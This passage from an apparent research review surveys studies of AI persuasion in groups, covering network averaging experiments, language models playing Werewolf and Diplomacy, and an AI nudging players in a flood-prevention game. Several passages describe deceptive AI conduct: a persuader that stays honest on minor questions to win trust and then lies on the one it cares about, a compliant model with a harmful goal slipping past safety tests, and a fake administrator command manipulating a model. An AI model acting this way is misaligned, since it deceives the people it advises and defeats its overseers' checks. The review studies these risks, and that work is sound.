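Even the AI with a bias of 10 improves the group's estimate if it has little influence. In this example, including an AI helps as long as its weight is less than twice the best weight, so the limit is 0.67 for a bias of 5 and 0.33 for a bias of 10. These figures assume that the people don't share the AI's bias. If they had all asked the same AI before the meeting, their own estimates would include part of its bias, and giving the AI less weight in the discussion wouldn't remove that part.

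Real groups may also give accurate members too little weight. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, had people in medium-sized groups repeatedly guess an unknown fact from a private clue and their neighbours' earlier guesses. People reacted too little to new information and didn't imitate better-informed neighbours enough. If the AI is the better-informed neighbour, making it more persuasive would help a group like this.

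### Gaining influence by repetition

An AI can gain influence by repeating itself, without making a better argument. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) define persuasion bias as failing to account for repetition in the information one receives. People in their model treat what they hear as new even when they have already heard it, directly or through somebody else. As a result, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

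Suppose the four people and the unbiased AI share their sales estimates in rounds. After each round, every person adopts the average of the five latest estimates, but the AI keeps its original estimate. After one round, all four people hold the same estimate, in which the AI's estimate has a weight of 0.2. In the next round, they include the AI's unchanged estimate in the average again, as if it were new information, and its weight rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. After k rounds, its weight is 1 − 0.8<sup>k</sup>, which is 0.49 after three rounds and 0.83 after eight.

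The first three rounds happen to help because the AI should have a weight of 0.5. After eight rounds, the people's estimate is less accurate than it was after one, although the AI has told them nothing new since the first round. If the AI had averaged the estimates as the people did, everyone would have agreed after one round and its weight would have stayed at 0.2. So an AI can have less influence if it is willing to revise its view, even when people count the same information more than once.

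Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied large networks in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. Each person starts with an independent, imperfect estimate of the truth. They proved that everyone's opinion converges to the truth as the network grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks toward zero. Otherwise, some of that person's error remains in the group's opinion, however many people take part. For example, an AI with a standard error of 5 and a fixed weight of 0.1 would leave a crowd of a million people with a standard error of at least 0.5. This could happen in an organisation where everyone consults the same assistant, because its weight need not shrink as more people join.

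A small group that everyone pays attention to can also prevent a crowd from learning the truth. Golub and Jackson found that how quickly people approach agreement is unrelated to whether they reach the truth.

### Talkers and listeners

Economists have tested persuasion bias by controlling whose estimates people can see. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, put 144 students in Barcelona into groups of four. Each group had to estimate a hidden number, and each member received a private signal equal to the number plus a random error. In each of 16 periods, members entered an estimate and then saw the latest estimates of the people they were connected to. They could always see a diagram of the connections. The group then started again with a new number, up to four times. For each number, the researchers paid members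 for their accuracy in one randomly chosen period, with €4 for a perfect estimate and €2 for one that was off by 20.

In 20 of the groups, the members formed a circle and each exchanged estimates with two neighbours. In the other 16, some members had larger audiences than others. The other three members all heard member 1, who heard only member 4. Members 3 and 4 had two listeners each, and member 2 had one.

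If members always adopt the plain average of the estimates they see, including their own, a member's eventual influence is the sum of contributions from everyone who hears them, including themselves. Each listener contributes their own influence weight multiplied by the share of their average that comes from the member. Being heard by influential people therefore increases a member's influence. Members 3 and 4 had equally large audiences, but member 4's included member 1, whom everybody heard. The predicted weights for members 1 to 4 were 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%.

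The researchers estimated the actual weights from the members' private signals and their estimates in the last eight periods. The weights were 36%, 7%, 22% and 34%, very close to the prediction and significantly different from equal weights. In the circle, they ranged from 19% to 29% and did not differ significantly from equal weights. Estimates within groups moved closer together, but no group ended with four identical ones. Equal weights would have been best because the four signals were equally reliable. The uneven weights raise the variance of the group's estimate by roughly a quarter, compared with a third if the group lost one of its four members.

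Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, had concluded instead that influence depends on listening to many people as well as on being heard by many. They also had groups of four exchange estimates, over 12 periods and with different connections. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Stanca, Pavesi and colleagues (2010) made the stronger claim that the most influential members are those who hear more people, rather than those heard by more people.

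Brandts and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 76 students in Valencia. They kept the connections from Corazzini and colleagues but used their own procedures. The table shows each member's influence weight in both experiments and the weight that plain averaging predicts.

| Member | Heard by | Hears | Predicted | Corazzini and colleagues | Brandts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
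| 1 | 3 others | 1 other | 42% | 27% | 46% |
| 2 | 1 other | 1 other | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| 3 | 1 other | 2 others | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| 4 | 1 other | 2 others | 32% | 31% | 29% |

In the experiment by Corazzini and colleagues, member 4 had slightly more influence than member 1, despite having only one listener. But member 1 had more influence than member 3, who heard more people than member 1 did, so these weights fit the 2012 paper's cautious conclusion better than the earlier claim. Brandts and colleagues found that the member with the largest audience had by far the most influence. They also tested two versions of the rule Corazzini and colleagues had proposed, that people give more weight to those who hear more people. Their estimates were statistically compatible with plain averaging, but not with either version of the rule.

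For the same set of connections, the weights that Corazzini and colleagues found raise the variance about 3% above its level with equal weights, while the weights from the Valencia experiment raise it by about 40%.

Brandts and colleagues suggest that their task may have been harder. Their participants didn't know how reliable the signals were, and might earn nothing even if they used the information perfectly. This may have discouraged them from thinking about where each estimate came from, so they took plain averages instead.

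The original experiment also couldn't isolate the effect of listening, because the members it compared differed both in how many people they heard and in how many heard them. Battiston and Stanca (2015), in *Boundedly Rational Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, separated the two in an experiment with 96 students in Milan. In each group of four, two members were heard by the same number of people, but one heard two people and the other heard one. Students took turns in each position, and the researchers varied the diagram's labels and layout in case students favoured the member labelled A or the one at the top left.

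Plain averaging predicts a weight of 32% for each of these two members. The one who heard two people had 29% and the one who heard one person had 22%, a clearly significant difference, so people give more weight to someone who has more sources. The other two members had weights of 27% and 21%, so the group's weights were close to equal and it lost almost no accuracy. The researchers had made this task relatively easy by asking students to estimate the average of the four signals, telling them to average whatever signals they knew, and listing on the screen all the estimates they had seen.

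Together, the experiments suggest that people correct for repetition when they can see where information comes from and have a simple way to combine it. None of them tested conversation, but a live discussion with an AI that writes hundreds of words at a time seems more likely to resemble the harder task.

He and colleagues treat Brandts and colleagues and Corazzini and colleagues as representing two views of who becomes influential, those who talk to many people or those who listen to many. They relate these views to persuasive and compliant tendencies in language models, but the connection is loose because participants in the network experiments exchanged only numbers and couldn't choose how much to talk or listen. Members who heard from more people gained influence because others could see from the diagram that they were better informed, not because they were accommodating.

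Accommodating others can reduce a member's influence weight, because less of the member's initial view remains. A member who collects and passes on what others know may greatly improve the group's decision while having almost no influence weight.

### Facts, lies and incentives

Averaging can find the right answer only if it lies among the members' initial views. In the hidden profile about a sporting event, Eldoron is the better city, but each of the five members' own facts favoured Myloria, so Myloria comes out ahead however we weight the members. A good discussion of this kind of problem brings out new facts, which changing the influence weights cannot do.

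The calculations also leave out strategic lying. In the yes-or-no formula, q is how often a persuader argues for the right answer, not how often it knows the answer. Claude's q in the quiz was only 0.5, although it saw the answers to most of the questions. A persuader with its own goals could be honest about 19 minor questions, giving the others good reason to trust it, and then lie about the one that matters to it. Its q would be 0.95, so according to the formula it would benefit the group.

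Finally, both calculations assume that everyone wants the right answer. A panelist who favors Novak out of friendship won't change their vote because of better evidence about Lee. In the game with the common pot, all four players can know what would earn them the most together and still keep their money, so a persuader would have to change what they are willing to do.

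## Persuasive and compliant models as players in group games

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who want the group to make the wrong decision, and the others try to find them by talking and voting. In a study by He and colleagues, language models played the game, some leaning toward persuading others and some toward accommodating them. The more compliant models won somewhat more often, and the researchers concluded that accommodation helps honest players cooperate and dishonest players hide.

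### The rules

Each game had eight players: two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a seer and a witch. The werewolves knew each other, but nobody else knew who they were. Every night, the werewolves agreed on a player to kill, and the seer found out whether one player was a werewolf. The witch had one antidote to save a player and one poison to kill one. During the day, each surviving player named a suspect and gave a reason, and then everyone voted. The player with the most votes left the game, unless the vote was tied.

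The villagers, the seer and the witch formed the good team, which won when both werewolves were gone. The werewolves won once the good team no longer outnumbered them.

The good team has to pool what its members know, as in a hidden profile, but sharing is risky because a seer who speaks up becomes an obvious target the next night, and a werewolf can falsely claim to be the seer. Persuasive ability could help either side, since a seer can use it to save the village and a werewolf can use it to turn the village against the real seer.

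### A questionnaire about persuasion

Before the games, each model answered DecisionQE, a set of 70 multiple-choice questions. The researchers adapted ten from the literature on persuasion, and 12 language models each wrote five more. The questions cover six areas, including marketing, negotiation and everyday decisions. For each question, the researchers decided in advance which option was more persuasive and scored it closer to 100, and scored the more compliant option closer to 0. A model's score is its average over all the questions. Each model took the questionnaire five times.

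The lowest scores were 86.0 for GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and 86.6 for ByteDance's Doubao 1.5. The highest were 92.3 for Google's Gemini 3.5 and 94.6 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. A model's score varied little between runs (standard deviation 0.6 to 2.1 points), so the gap between the top and the bottom is probably real. But all the models scored close to the persuasive end of the scale, and the "compliant" ones chose the persuasive options only a little less often.

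Most of the questions also test knowledge of persuasion techniques rather than what the model itself would do. One asks how to use the "foot-in-the-door" technique to get agreement to a large request (start with a small, related one). Another asks for the six basic principles of influence. A model that has learned from textbooks on persuasion could answer these questions correctly regardless of how it behaves in conversation.

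For some questions, the textbook answer is to accommodate the other person, such as by listening to a colleague and acknowledging their concerns. He and colleagues print the questions without a scoring key, so it isn't clear whether such an answer counts as persuasive or compliant. The scores don't measure persuasive ability, and they may therefore reflect knowledge about persuasion more than a tendency to persuade.

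### Games with random roles

Each model played 24 games with randomly assigned roles, and the researchers ran the set three times, for a total of 72 games per model. They limited response length so that talkative models would have no advantage. The table shows the range of results for the models near each end of the scale.

| | More persuasive models | More compliant models |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 40.28–51.39% | 54.17–56.94% |
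| Roles identified correctly | 35.42–41.67% | 43.75–52.78% |
| Average rounds survived | 2.94–3.15 | 3.10–3.24 |

He and colleagues suggest that persuasive models accuse others, defend themselves and steer the discussion, which makes them more visible. Visibility can help a player who needs to rally others, but in a hidden-role game it also attracts scrutiny. Accommodating models draw less attention and take in more of what others say, somewhat like the participants in the network experiments who heard from more people.

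The differences in win rates are small for this number of games. The 95% confidence interval for a model's win rate extends about 11 percentage points in each direction. The best of the more persuasive models won 37 of its 72 games, and the worst of the more compliant ones won 39. Even for the largest gap, 29 wins against 41, the interval for the difference runs from just above zero to 33 percentage points. The largest of many gaps is also the one most likely to be partly due to chance.

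In their abstract, the researchers write that stronger persuasive tendency "does not significantly improve group outcomes", but they report no significance test. Even a nonsignificant result wouldn't show that persuasive tendency has no effect, because 72 games are too few to reliably detect a difference of 5 or even 10 points.

Still, the more compliant models did better on wins and on identifying roles, with no overlap between the two ranges, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Differences in general ability could also explain the result. OpenAI's GPT 3.5 is years older than most of the other models, but its questionnaire score was 91.1, the same as the newer GPT 4.1's. If weaker reasoners are more common among the more persuasive models, those models would misidentify more werewolves and lose more games, whatever their style of conversation.

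The overall win rate is also a poor measure of how well the group decides. A quarter of the players are werewolves, and a model that wins as a werewolf has helped the village decide badly. A model that deceived everyone as a werewolf and contributed nothing as a villager could still have a respectable win rate.

### Games with chosen roles

The researchers then fixed the roles in six ways and ran 20 games with each. The table lists the six setups by how often the good team won. In each row, the models not listed were the villagers.

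| Werewolves | Seer and witch | Good team won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 3.5 and GPT 4.1 | GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5 | 90% |
| GPT 3.5 and GPT 4.1 | Gemini 3.5 and Qwen2.5 | 90% |
| GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 and Qwen2.5 | GPT 3.5 and GPT 4.1 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 | GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5 | 55% |
| GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5 | GPT 3.5 and GPT 4.1 | 55% |

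In these games, the GPT models, Gemini and Qwen were the more persuasive models, and Claude, DeepSeek, GLM and Doubao were the more compliant ones. The werewolves' highest win rate was 45%, in two of the allocations that gave compliant models the role. Their lowest was 10%, when the two GPT models were the werewolves. He and colleagues concluded that compliance supports cooperation when a model has an honest role and helps it avoid detection when it has a dishonest one. They warned that safety tests could miss a compliant model with a harmful goal because it would seem cooperative, while a persuasive one would be easier to detect.

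The evidence on concealment is mixed. GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5, which had the lowest questionnaire scores, were the werewolves in two allocations. They won 9 of 20 games when the GPT models were the seer and the witch, but only 4 of 20 when Claude and DeepSeek were, slightly fewer than Gemini and Qwen won (5 of 20). The werewolves' own tendencies were the same both times, so the difference is perhaps because Claude and DeepSeek are better at the seer and witch roles.

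The case looks stronger when the allocations are added together, but the difference may come from two weak werewolves, one of them an old model, rather than from persuasive tendency. Compliant werewolves won 22 of 60 games and persuasive ones won 9 of 60, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. However, the same two GPT models were the werewolves in 40 of the 60 games with persuasive werewolves, and they won only four. Without those games, persuasive werewolves won 5 of 20, and the difference between that and 22 of 60 is well within the range of chance.

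The good team won 45 of 60 games when compliant models were the seer and the witch, and 44 of 60 when persuasive models were. The two sets of games had different werewolves and villagers, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it provides almost no evidence that being more cooperative helped compliant models use the most valuable information.

### One person among seven models

He and colleagues also had people play with the models. Twenty people took a version of the questionnaire, and their scores were lower and more varied than the models' scores. Twelve qualified to play by finishing in 700 to 1,400 seconds and scoring at least 35. The minimum score may have removed careless respondents, but it also excluded the people the questionnaire rated most compliant.

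Each game had one person and seven models. The person's team won 7 of 10 games when the person had a good role and 8 of 10 when the person was a werewolf. The researchers consider this consistent with the games between models. But with only ten games of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals for the win rates are about 40% to 89% and 49% to 94%.

These games also didn't compare more persuasive people with less persuasive ones or vary how persuasive the models were, so they can't show how a more persuasive model would affect a mixed group. The human werewolves may have won so often because they were more compliant than the models, as the researchers' theory implies, or because people are better at lying in this game.

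The researchers published transcripts of four of these games. In one, the person was a werewolf who claimed to be the seer and vouched for a villager played by Gemini. The next day, the person accused the real seer of being a werewolf. Gemini said it firmly supported the person, and Claude leaned the same way. But both then voted to remove the person, who was eliminated with four of the six votes. The other werewolf, GPT 4.1, had mostly echoed other players' suspicions. It survived until the end, and the werewolves won.

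This game fits the idea that assertive players attract scrutiny while quieter ones escape it. But the person's false claims may also have protected GPT 4.1 by confusing everyone. And when models vote against someone they have just agreed with, it is hard to tell whether talking to them affects their votes.

In another game, the person was a villager and correctly suspected GPT 4.1, pointing out that it had accused them before they spoke. Three models then replied that they most wanted to hear the person's explanation, which they had just been given. Those three and a fourth model voted the person out. The good team still won on the second day.

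Much of what the models wrote in these transcripts is formulaic. In one round of one game, four different models used the sentence "I will first look at speeches and votes rather than locking in a judgment." In both games with a human villager, each werewolf said that someone's perspective looked like "agenda-setting", and nobody on the good team used the phrase. The wording seems to have depended more on a model's role than on which model it was. If different models write nearly the same speeches, differences in their persuasive tendency can't affect the game much.

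The transcripts also label some models differently from the study's list (Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of 4.5, for example), so the questionnaire scores may not apply to the versions that played. He and colleagues also don't explain the "assigned decision type" that shaped each player's statements. If the types included instructions about how assertive to be, the games tested those instructions rather than the models' own tendencies.

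### Training models to get the reply they want

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that training models to persuade made them better at the same kind of game. Their paper, *The Stackelberg Speaker*, is named after an economic model in which a leader acts first, anticipating how a follower will respond. They treated each speaker in Werewolf as the leader and the next speaker as the follower.

Suppose a villager wants to accuse player 3. A large language model drafts the villager's remark and lists three replies it wants from the next player, such as a promise to vote for player 3. It also lists three it doesn't want, such as the retort that a baseless accusation makes the villager look like a werewolf. A smaller model, the refiner, rewrites the remark in eight ways. Another model then estimates how likely each reply would be after each version, and the version's reward is

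sum of log P(wanted reply) − sum of log P(unwanted reply)

A version that doubles the probability of one wanted reply and halves that of one unwanted reply gains 2 × log 2, or about 1.39. Training makes the refiner more likely to write remarks that score above the average of the eight. The reward measures a remark's estimated influence on the next speaker, a kind of persuasive ability, rather than how assertive the remark sounds.

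The researchers tested the refiner in matches between two teams of the same kind of player, where only one team used it. The table shows how often each side won with and without the refiner. Each figure is based on 50 matches. Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf are also games with hidden roles.

| Game | Side | Without refiner | With refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | Villagers | 18% | 52% |
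| Werewolf | Werewolves | 80% | 88% |
| Avalon | Good | 72% | 72% |
| Avalon | Evil | 16% | 50% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | Villagers | 56% | 76% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | Werewolves | 40% | 46% |

The gains for the villagers in Werewolf and the evil side in Avalon are too large to be due to chance. Both sides had been losing most of their games, so they had the most room to improve. The werewolves' 8-point gain amounts to four matches.

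Persuasive training therefore improved the village's decisions in one game, but in another it helped the evil side and made the honest players' results worse. The villagers may have improved because a village loses when its votes scatter, and persuasion can concentrate those votes on one suspect. That helps only if the suspect is a werewolf often enough. The researchers didn't test matches in which both sides used the refiner, so it isn't clear who would benefit if all players became more persuasive.

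They also ran 500 matches among randomly mixed players. The refiner raised the win rate of one type of player from 17.5% to 22.6% as a villager and from 79.0% to 82.1% as a werewolf. It raised a stronger type's win rate from 24.9% to 29.1% as a villager and from 72.8% to 84.2% as a werewolf. A single persuasive player made much less difference to the village than a whole team of them did.

Finally, 16 volunteers played five games each with six AI players. The refiner reduced the average number of votes per game against the weaker type of player from 3.21 to 2.34, and against the stronger type from 1.83 to 1.58. Votes from the human player alone fell from 1.58 to 1.08 against the weaker type and from 0.54 to 0.39 against the stronger. Win rates rose from 20.7% to 28.8% for the weaker type and from 41.3% to 44.1% for the stronger, but these increases could be due to chance in 80 games.

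These results don't fit the idea that persuasion attracts scrutiny, at least if persuasion means persuasive ability. The two studies may both be right, because a model can get the reply it wants without being assertive. For example, a mild remark that makes the next player suspect someone else would earn a high reward. However, the refiner also wrote longer remarks during training. Unlike He and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues didn't hold length constant, so some of the refiner's success may come from saying more.

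### Cicero and Diplomacy

Before these studies, researchers had already asked whether an AI wins group games by persuading people. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, which support their armies and fleets. A player who captures 18 centres wins. Players negotiate in private before each move and then all reveal their orders at once. Promises are not binding, so players have to find allies and decide when to betray them.

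In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model for negotiating with a planning system for choosing moves. In an online league, it scored more than twice the average of the human players. The score doesn't show whether this success came from negotiating or planning, though press reports credited Cicero with a talent for negotiation.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) separated the two. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered their planned moves, and the researchers took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They counted a message as an attempt at persuasion if it suggested a move to another player, and as successful if that player made the move without having planned it beforehand.

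Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had been as good as the human players. With each of the seven powers, it also finished with more supply centres on average than people did. Its lead ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy (4.1 against 3.9) to 6.9 as Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

But Cicero was less persuasive than people were. The table shows how often attempts succeeded.

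| Persuader | Persuading a person | Persuading Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero tried to persuade in about the same share of their messages, around 8%. A program detected the attempts and successes. In a sample that the researchers checked, 81% of the cases of persuasion it flagged were real, and it found 72% of the real ones. The study didn't include a comparison with players who received no suggestion, so the success rates probably include some moves that players would have switched to on their own.

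Part of the gap may come from distrust rather than from how well Cicero argued. The players knew there were bots in the game and became good at spotting them. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's messages. Yet Cicero seems to have broken fewer commitments, in 0.76% of its messages to people compared with 1.5% of messages between people. These last two figures are rough, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real. People also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other.

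In another 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three used Cicero's full language ability, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. Copies in the best condition gained only 0.2 more supply centres than copies sending random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

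So Cicero's messages to its copies barely mattered, but the copies were also hard to persuade. Messages might matter more in games against people, who took Cicero's suggestions somewhat more often. To test this, Wongkamjan and colleagues planned more games with people in which Cicero could send only messages about moves.

Some evidence suggests that talking did contribute to Cicero's play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy player who co-authored the paper that introduced Cicero, observed that Cicero learned to exploit features of the communication phase. An expert can notice tactics that a count of successful suggestions misses, but an expert's impression doesn't show how many games those tactics won.

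Human players who negotiate more tend to do better in Diplomacy. For *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label eight tactics in the messages from about 4,000 games between people. Players who used any of the tactics tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), and weakest for sharing personal thoughts (0.13). Eventual winners used the tactics more often than losers did, even when the researchers compared players with the same number of centres.

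These correlations are modest, and they don't show that the tactics caused the gains. A player with good prospects may find more people willing to talk. Long messages also tend to contain more tactics, so it is hard to separate how people negotiated from how much they wrote. Still, both persuasive behaviour, such as reasoning about moves, and accommodating behaviour, such as apologies and reassurance, correlated with success, so neither appears better from these results.

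### General models at the Diplomacy board

Later models can play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had a range of models play France against six copies of a small model called Devstral. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even as its army grew, while Kimi K2 was less popular. On a score that rewards survival, territory and a quick victory, o3 led Kimi K2 by a statistically significant 3.1 points when players could not negotiate, but by only 0.65 points, which was not significant, when they could.

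The researchers had suspected that good relationships might hold o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The main comparison used 20 games per model, so the lead with negotiation is very uncertain. The researchers also didn't report testing whether the two leads differed.

Duffy and colleagues also tested which kinds of persuasion work on a model. They set up a position in which every other power saw Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships in one round of messages. Mistral-Small, another small model, played all the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies changed its attitude much more often than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. A fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these methods and shifted attitudes more than twice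 as far. If other models react similarly, a group with several AI members can't count on them to favour the best argument, although newer and larger models may be harder to fool.

Cicero's planning skill can also help people who make the decisions themselves. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, adapted Cicero to suggest moves and messages to individual players in a dozen games. The advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes surpass them. Reading it could help even players who didn't follow it, perhaps because it alerted them to threats or opportunities they had missed.

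## Persuading people to contribute to a common good

Cicero's advice helped novice Diplomacy players pursue their own interests. In a social dilemma, what helps one player may hurt the group, so a persuader who wants the group to do well has to change how much people are willing to give or how much they expect others to give. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could do this by chatting privately with each member of a small group. Groups did somewhat better when the AI argued for larger contributions and much worse when it argued for smaller ones.

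### The collective risk game

In a collective risk game, a group must raise a fixed amount to prevent a disaster, which in this experiment was a fictional flood. In each of five rounds, five players get 10 tokens each and choose how many to contribute. If the contributions add up to at least 30, there is no flood and the players keep the tokens they didn't contribute. If the total falls short, there is an 80% chance that the flood wipes out everyone's remaining tokens for that round. Players see the group's total but not who gave what. Each token a player keeps is worth 5 cents, on top of a fixed payment of $3.

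An equal share of the target is 6 tokens. If everyone gives 6, each player keeps 4. If nobody gives anything, each player has a 20% chance of keeping 10, or 2 on average. Everyone is therefore better off if the group reaches the target, but each player would prefer the others to contribute the tokens, unlike the villagers in Werewolf, who win or lose together.

A player's best choice depends on how much the others give. If they give 24 tokens, a player who adds 6 reaches the target and keeps 4 for certain, while a player who adds nothing keeps 2 on average. If the others give 30, the group is already safe, and a player who adds nothing keeps all 10. If they give only 20, the player would have to give all 10 to reach the target, so giving nothing is again better.

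More generally, suppose the others give T tokens, with T between 20 and 30. Reaching the target then takes 30 − T tokens and leaves the player with T − 20, which is more than 2 only if T is above 22. A player who knows T has no reason to give any other amount above zero, because tokens are wasted if they leave the group short of the target or take it past 30.

| Others give | Needed to reach the target | Tokens left after reaching it | Average tokens left after giving nothing | Better choice |
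|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Give nothing |
| 28 | 2 | 8 | 2 | Give 2 |
| 24 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Give 6 |
| 22 | 8 | 2 | 2 | Equal on average |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 2 | Give nothing |

In the earlier example of a common pot that the experimenter doubles, each person always earned more by keeping their money. In this game, a group can settle into either contributing or not contributing. If everyone gives 6, nobody gains by giving less, because the group would then miss the target. But if nobody gives anything, nobody gains by contributing first, because one player's 10 tokens can't prevent the flood.

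Players choose without knowing T, so they have to rely on their expectations. Suppose a player thinks that the others will either give their full 24 tokens, with probability r, or fall short. Giving 6 leaves the player with 4 tokens in the first case and 0.8 on average in the second. Giving nothing leaves 2 on average in both. Giving 6 is therefore the better of the two if

4r + 0.8(1 − r) > 2

which holds if r is above 0.375. A player who thinks there is a 60% chance that the others will do their share should give 6. If an AI lowers that estimate to 30%, the player should give nothing, even though neither the rules nor the player's own wishes have changed.

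A private conversation with an AI changes only one player's expectation of what the others will give. The AI can convince that player that everybody will give 6, but the other four haven't heard the conversation and may give less. When an AI persuades someone to donate to charity, by contrast, the money helps regardless of what other donors do.

### Private chats with two opposite goals

Møller and colleagues recruited 1,283 people online and analysed 307 games. They randomly assigned groups to six conditions, with 50 to 52 games in each. In the control condition, players chose a contribution within 30 seconds. In a second condition, players made a pledge, read a fixed message in favour of high contributions, and then confirmed or revised it.

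In the other four conditions, players made a pledge, chatted privately with a language model for at least 30 seconds and then made their final choice. The AI encouraged larger contributions in two of these conditions and smaller ones in the other two. All members of a group talked to an AI with the same goal. For each goal, one version used the same approach with everyone and another adapted its arguments to the player's social value orientation.

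Social value orientation is how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and somebody else. The researchers measured it before the game with nine choices between imaginary payments. In one choice, a cooperative person would take $480 for each person, and an individualistic person would take $540 for themselves and $280 for the other. A competitive person would take $480 for themselves and $80 for the other, giving up $60 to be further ahead. Players received a label only if at least six of their nine choices fit it, and nobody qualified as competitive.

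The tailored cooperative AI had instructions to tell cooperative players that others were counting on them, and to tell individualistic players that contributing was insurance for their own earnings. The tailored selfish AI had instructions to warn cooperative players that others would exploit their generosity, and to tell individualistic players that each token they contributed was lost money. Both selfish versions were also told to play down the risk of a flood.

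The AI's instructions included the rules and the player's own pledges, but not the other players' pledges. The AI therefore had little basis for telling the player whether the others would do their share.

### More targets met, or far fewer

The table shows the averages for each condition.

| Condition | Targets met, out of 5 | Contribution per round | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
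| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI, not tailored | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI, not tailored | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

Control groups reached the target in 75% of rounds. The cooperative AI raised this to about 85%, while the selfish AI lowered it to 51% without tailoring and 41% with it. The fixed message made almost no difference over the whole game, so the chance to reconsider a pledge can't explain the chats' effect.

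Earnings are a better measure of how well the group did, because contributions cost money. If all five players gave exactly 6 tokens in every round, each would earn a bonus of $1.00. The cooperative AI raised the average bonus by only 3 or 4 cents. Players paid for their larger contributions, and some of those tokens went to groups that would have reached the target anyway. Five players who each give 6.62 tokens contribute about 33, three more than they need.

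The selfish AI was instructed to maximise the player's own earnings, but it lowered the average bonus by 14 cents (21%) without tailoring and 19 cents (28%) with it. Its advice might have worked for a player if nobody else had received it. In one chat, a player reasoned that the group had collected 31 tokens when they gave 8, so giving 7 would still leave it at 30. This is correct if nobody else changes their contribution, but if two players follow the same reasoning, the group ends up with 29 and will probably lose everything.

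Tailoring did not make the cooperative AI more effective over the whole game, which fits the small benefit of tailoring in the British experiments on political persuasion. In the first round, however, the tailored version raised contributions and success the most. Players who exchanged more messages with the AI tended to change their pledges more. But they chose how much to write, so those who wrote more may already have been more open to changing their minds.

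The chats may have affected who stayed in the game. When a player dropped out, the target fell by 6 tokens, and the researchers excluded games with fewer than three people. The analysed games averaged 4.6 players in the control condition and between 3.8 and 4.3 in the chat conditions. If people who disliked the chats were more likely to leave, this could have somewhat distorted the comparison with the control group. Dropout is unlikely to explain the large gap between the cooperative and selfish AI conditions, because they lost similar numbers of players.

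The experiment shows that the direction of persuasion matters a great deal. It also suggests that a model better at carrying out either set of instructions would have larger effects, but it doesn't measure how much larger, because it didn't compare a more persuasive model with a less persuasive one.

### Did the cooperative effect really fade?

Møller and colleagues report that the cooperative AI's effect appeared to fade after the first round, although players kept talking to it and it kept asking them to contribute more. The selfish AI's effect remained significant throughout the game. In the quiz experiment, Claude's advantage faded as people caught it making false claims. Players in the flood game had less reason to stop trusting the AI, but after the first round they could also use the group's previous total as a guide.

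Some of the fading may be due to the small sample. With about 50 games per condition, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between success rates of 75% and 86% in a single round is about ±15 percentage points. An effect of this size could last through all five rounds without being statistically significant in any of them. The selfish AI's effect was two to three times as large, so it was easier to detect.

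The totals also suggest that the benefit didn't come from the first round alone. The untailored cooperative AI helped groups meet 0.54 more targets per game, and the first round could account for all of that only if its success rate rose by 54 percentage points.

### Why selfish persuasion had a larger effect

The difference between the effects of the selfish and cooperative AIs could mean that people are easier to persuade to be selfish than to cooperate. Another possible explanation is that groups had more room to get worse than to improve. Control groups already met 3.75 of the five targets, so the cooperative AI could add at most 1.25, which is less than the 1.71 that the tailored selfish AI removed.

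The cooperative and selfish AIs were about equally effective if we instead compare each effect with the largest one possible. The cooperative AI eliminated 43% of the control groups' failures without tailoring and 36% with it. The selfish AI eliminated 32% of their successes without tailoring and 46% with it. Contributions also started high, averaging 6.30, which meant that many players were already giving more than their share and had little reason to give more.

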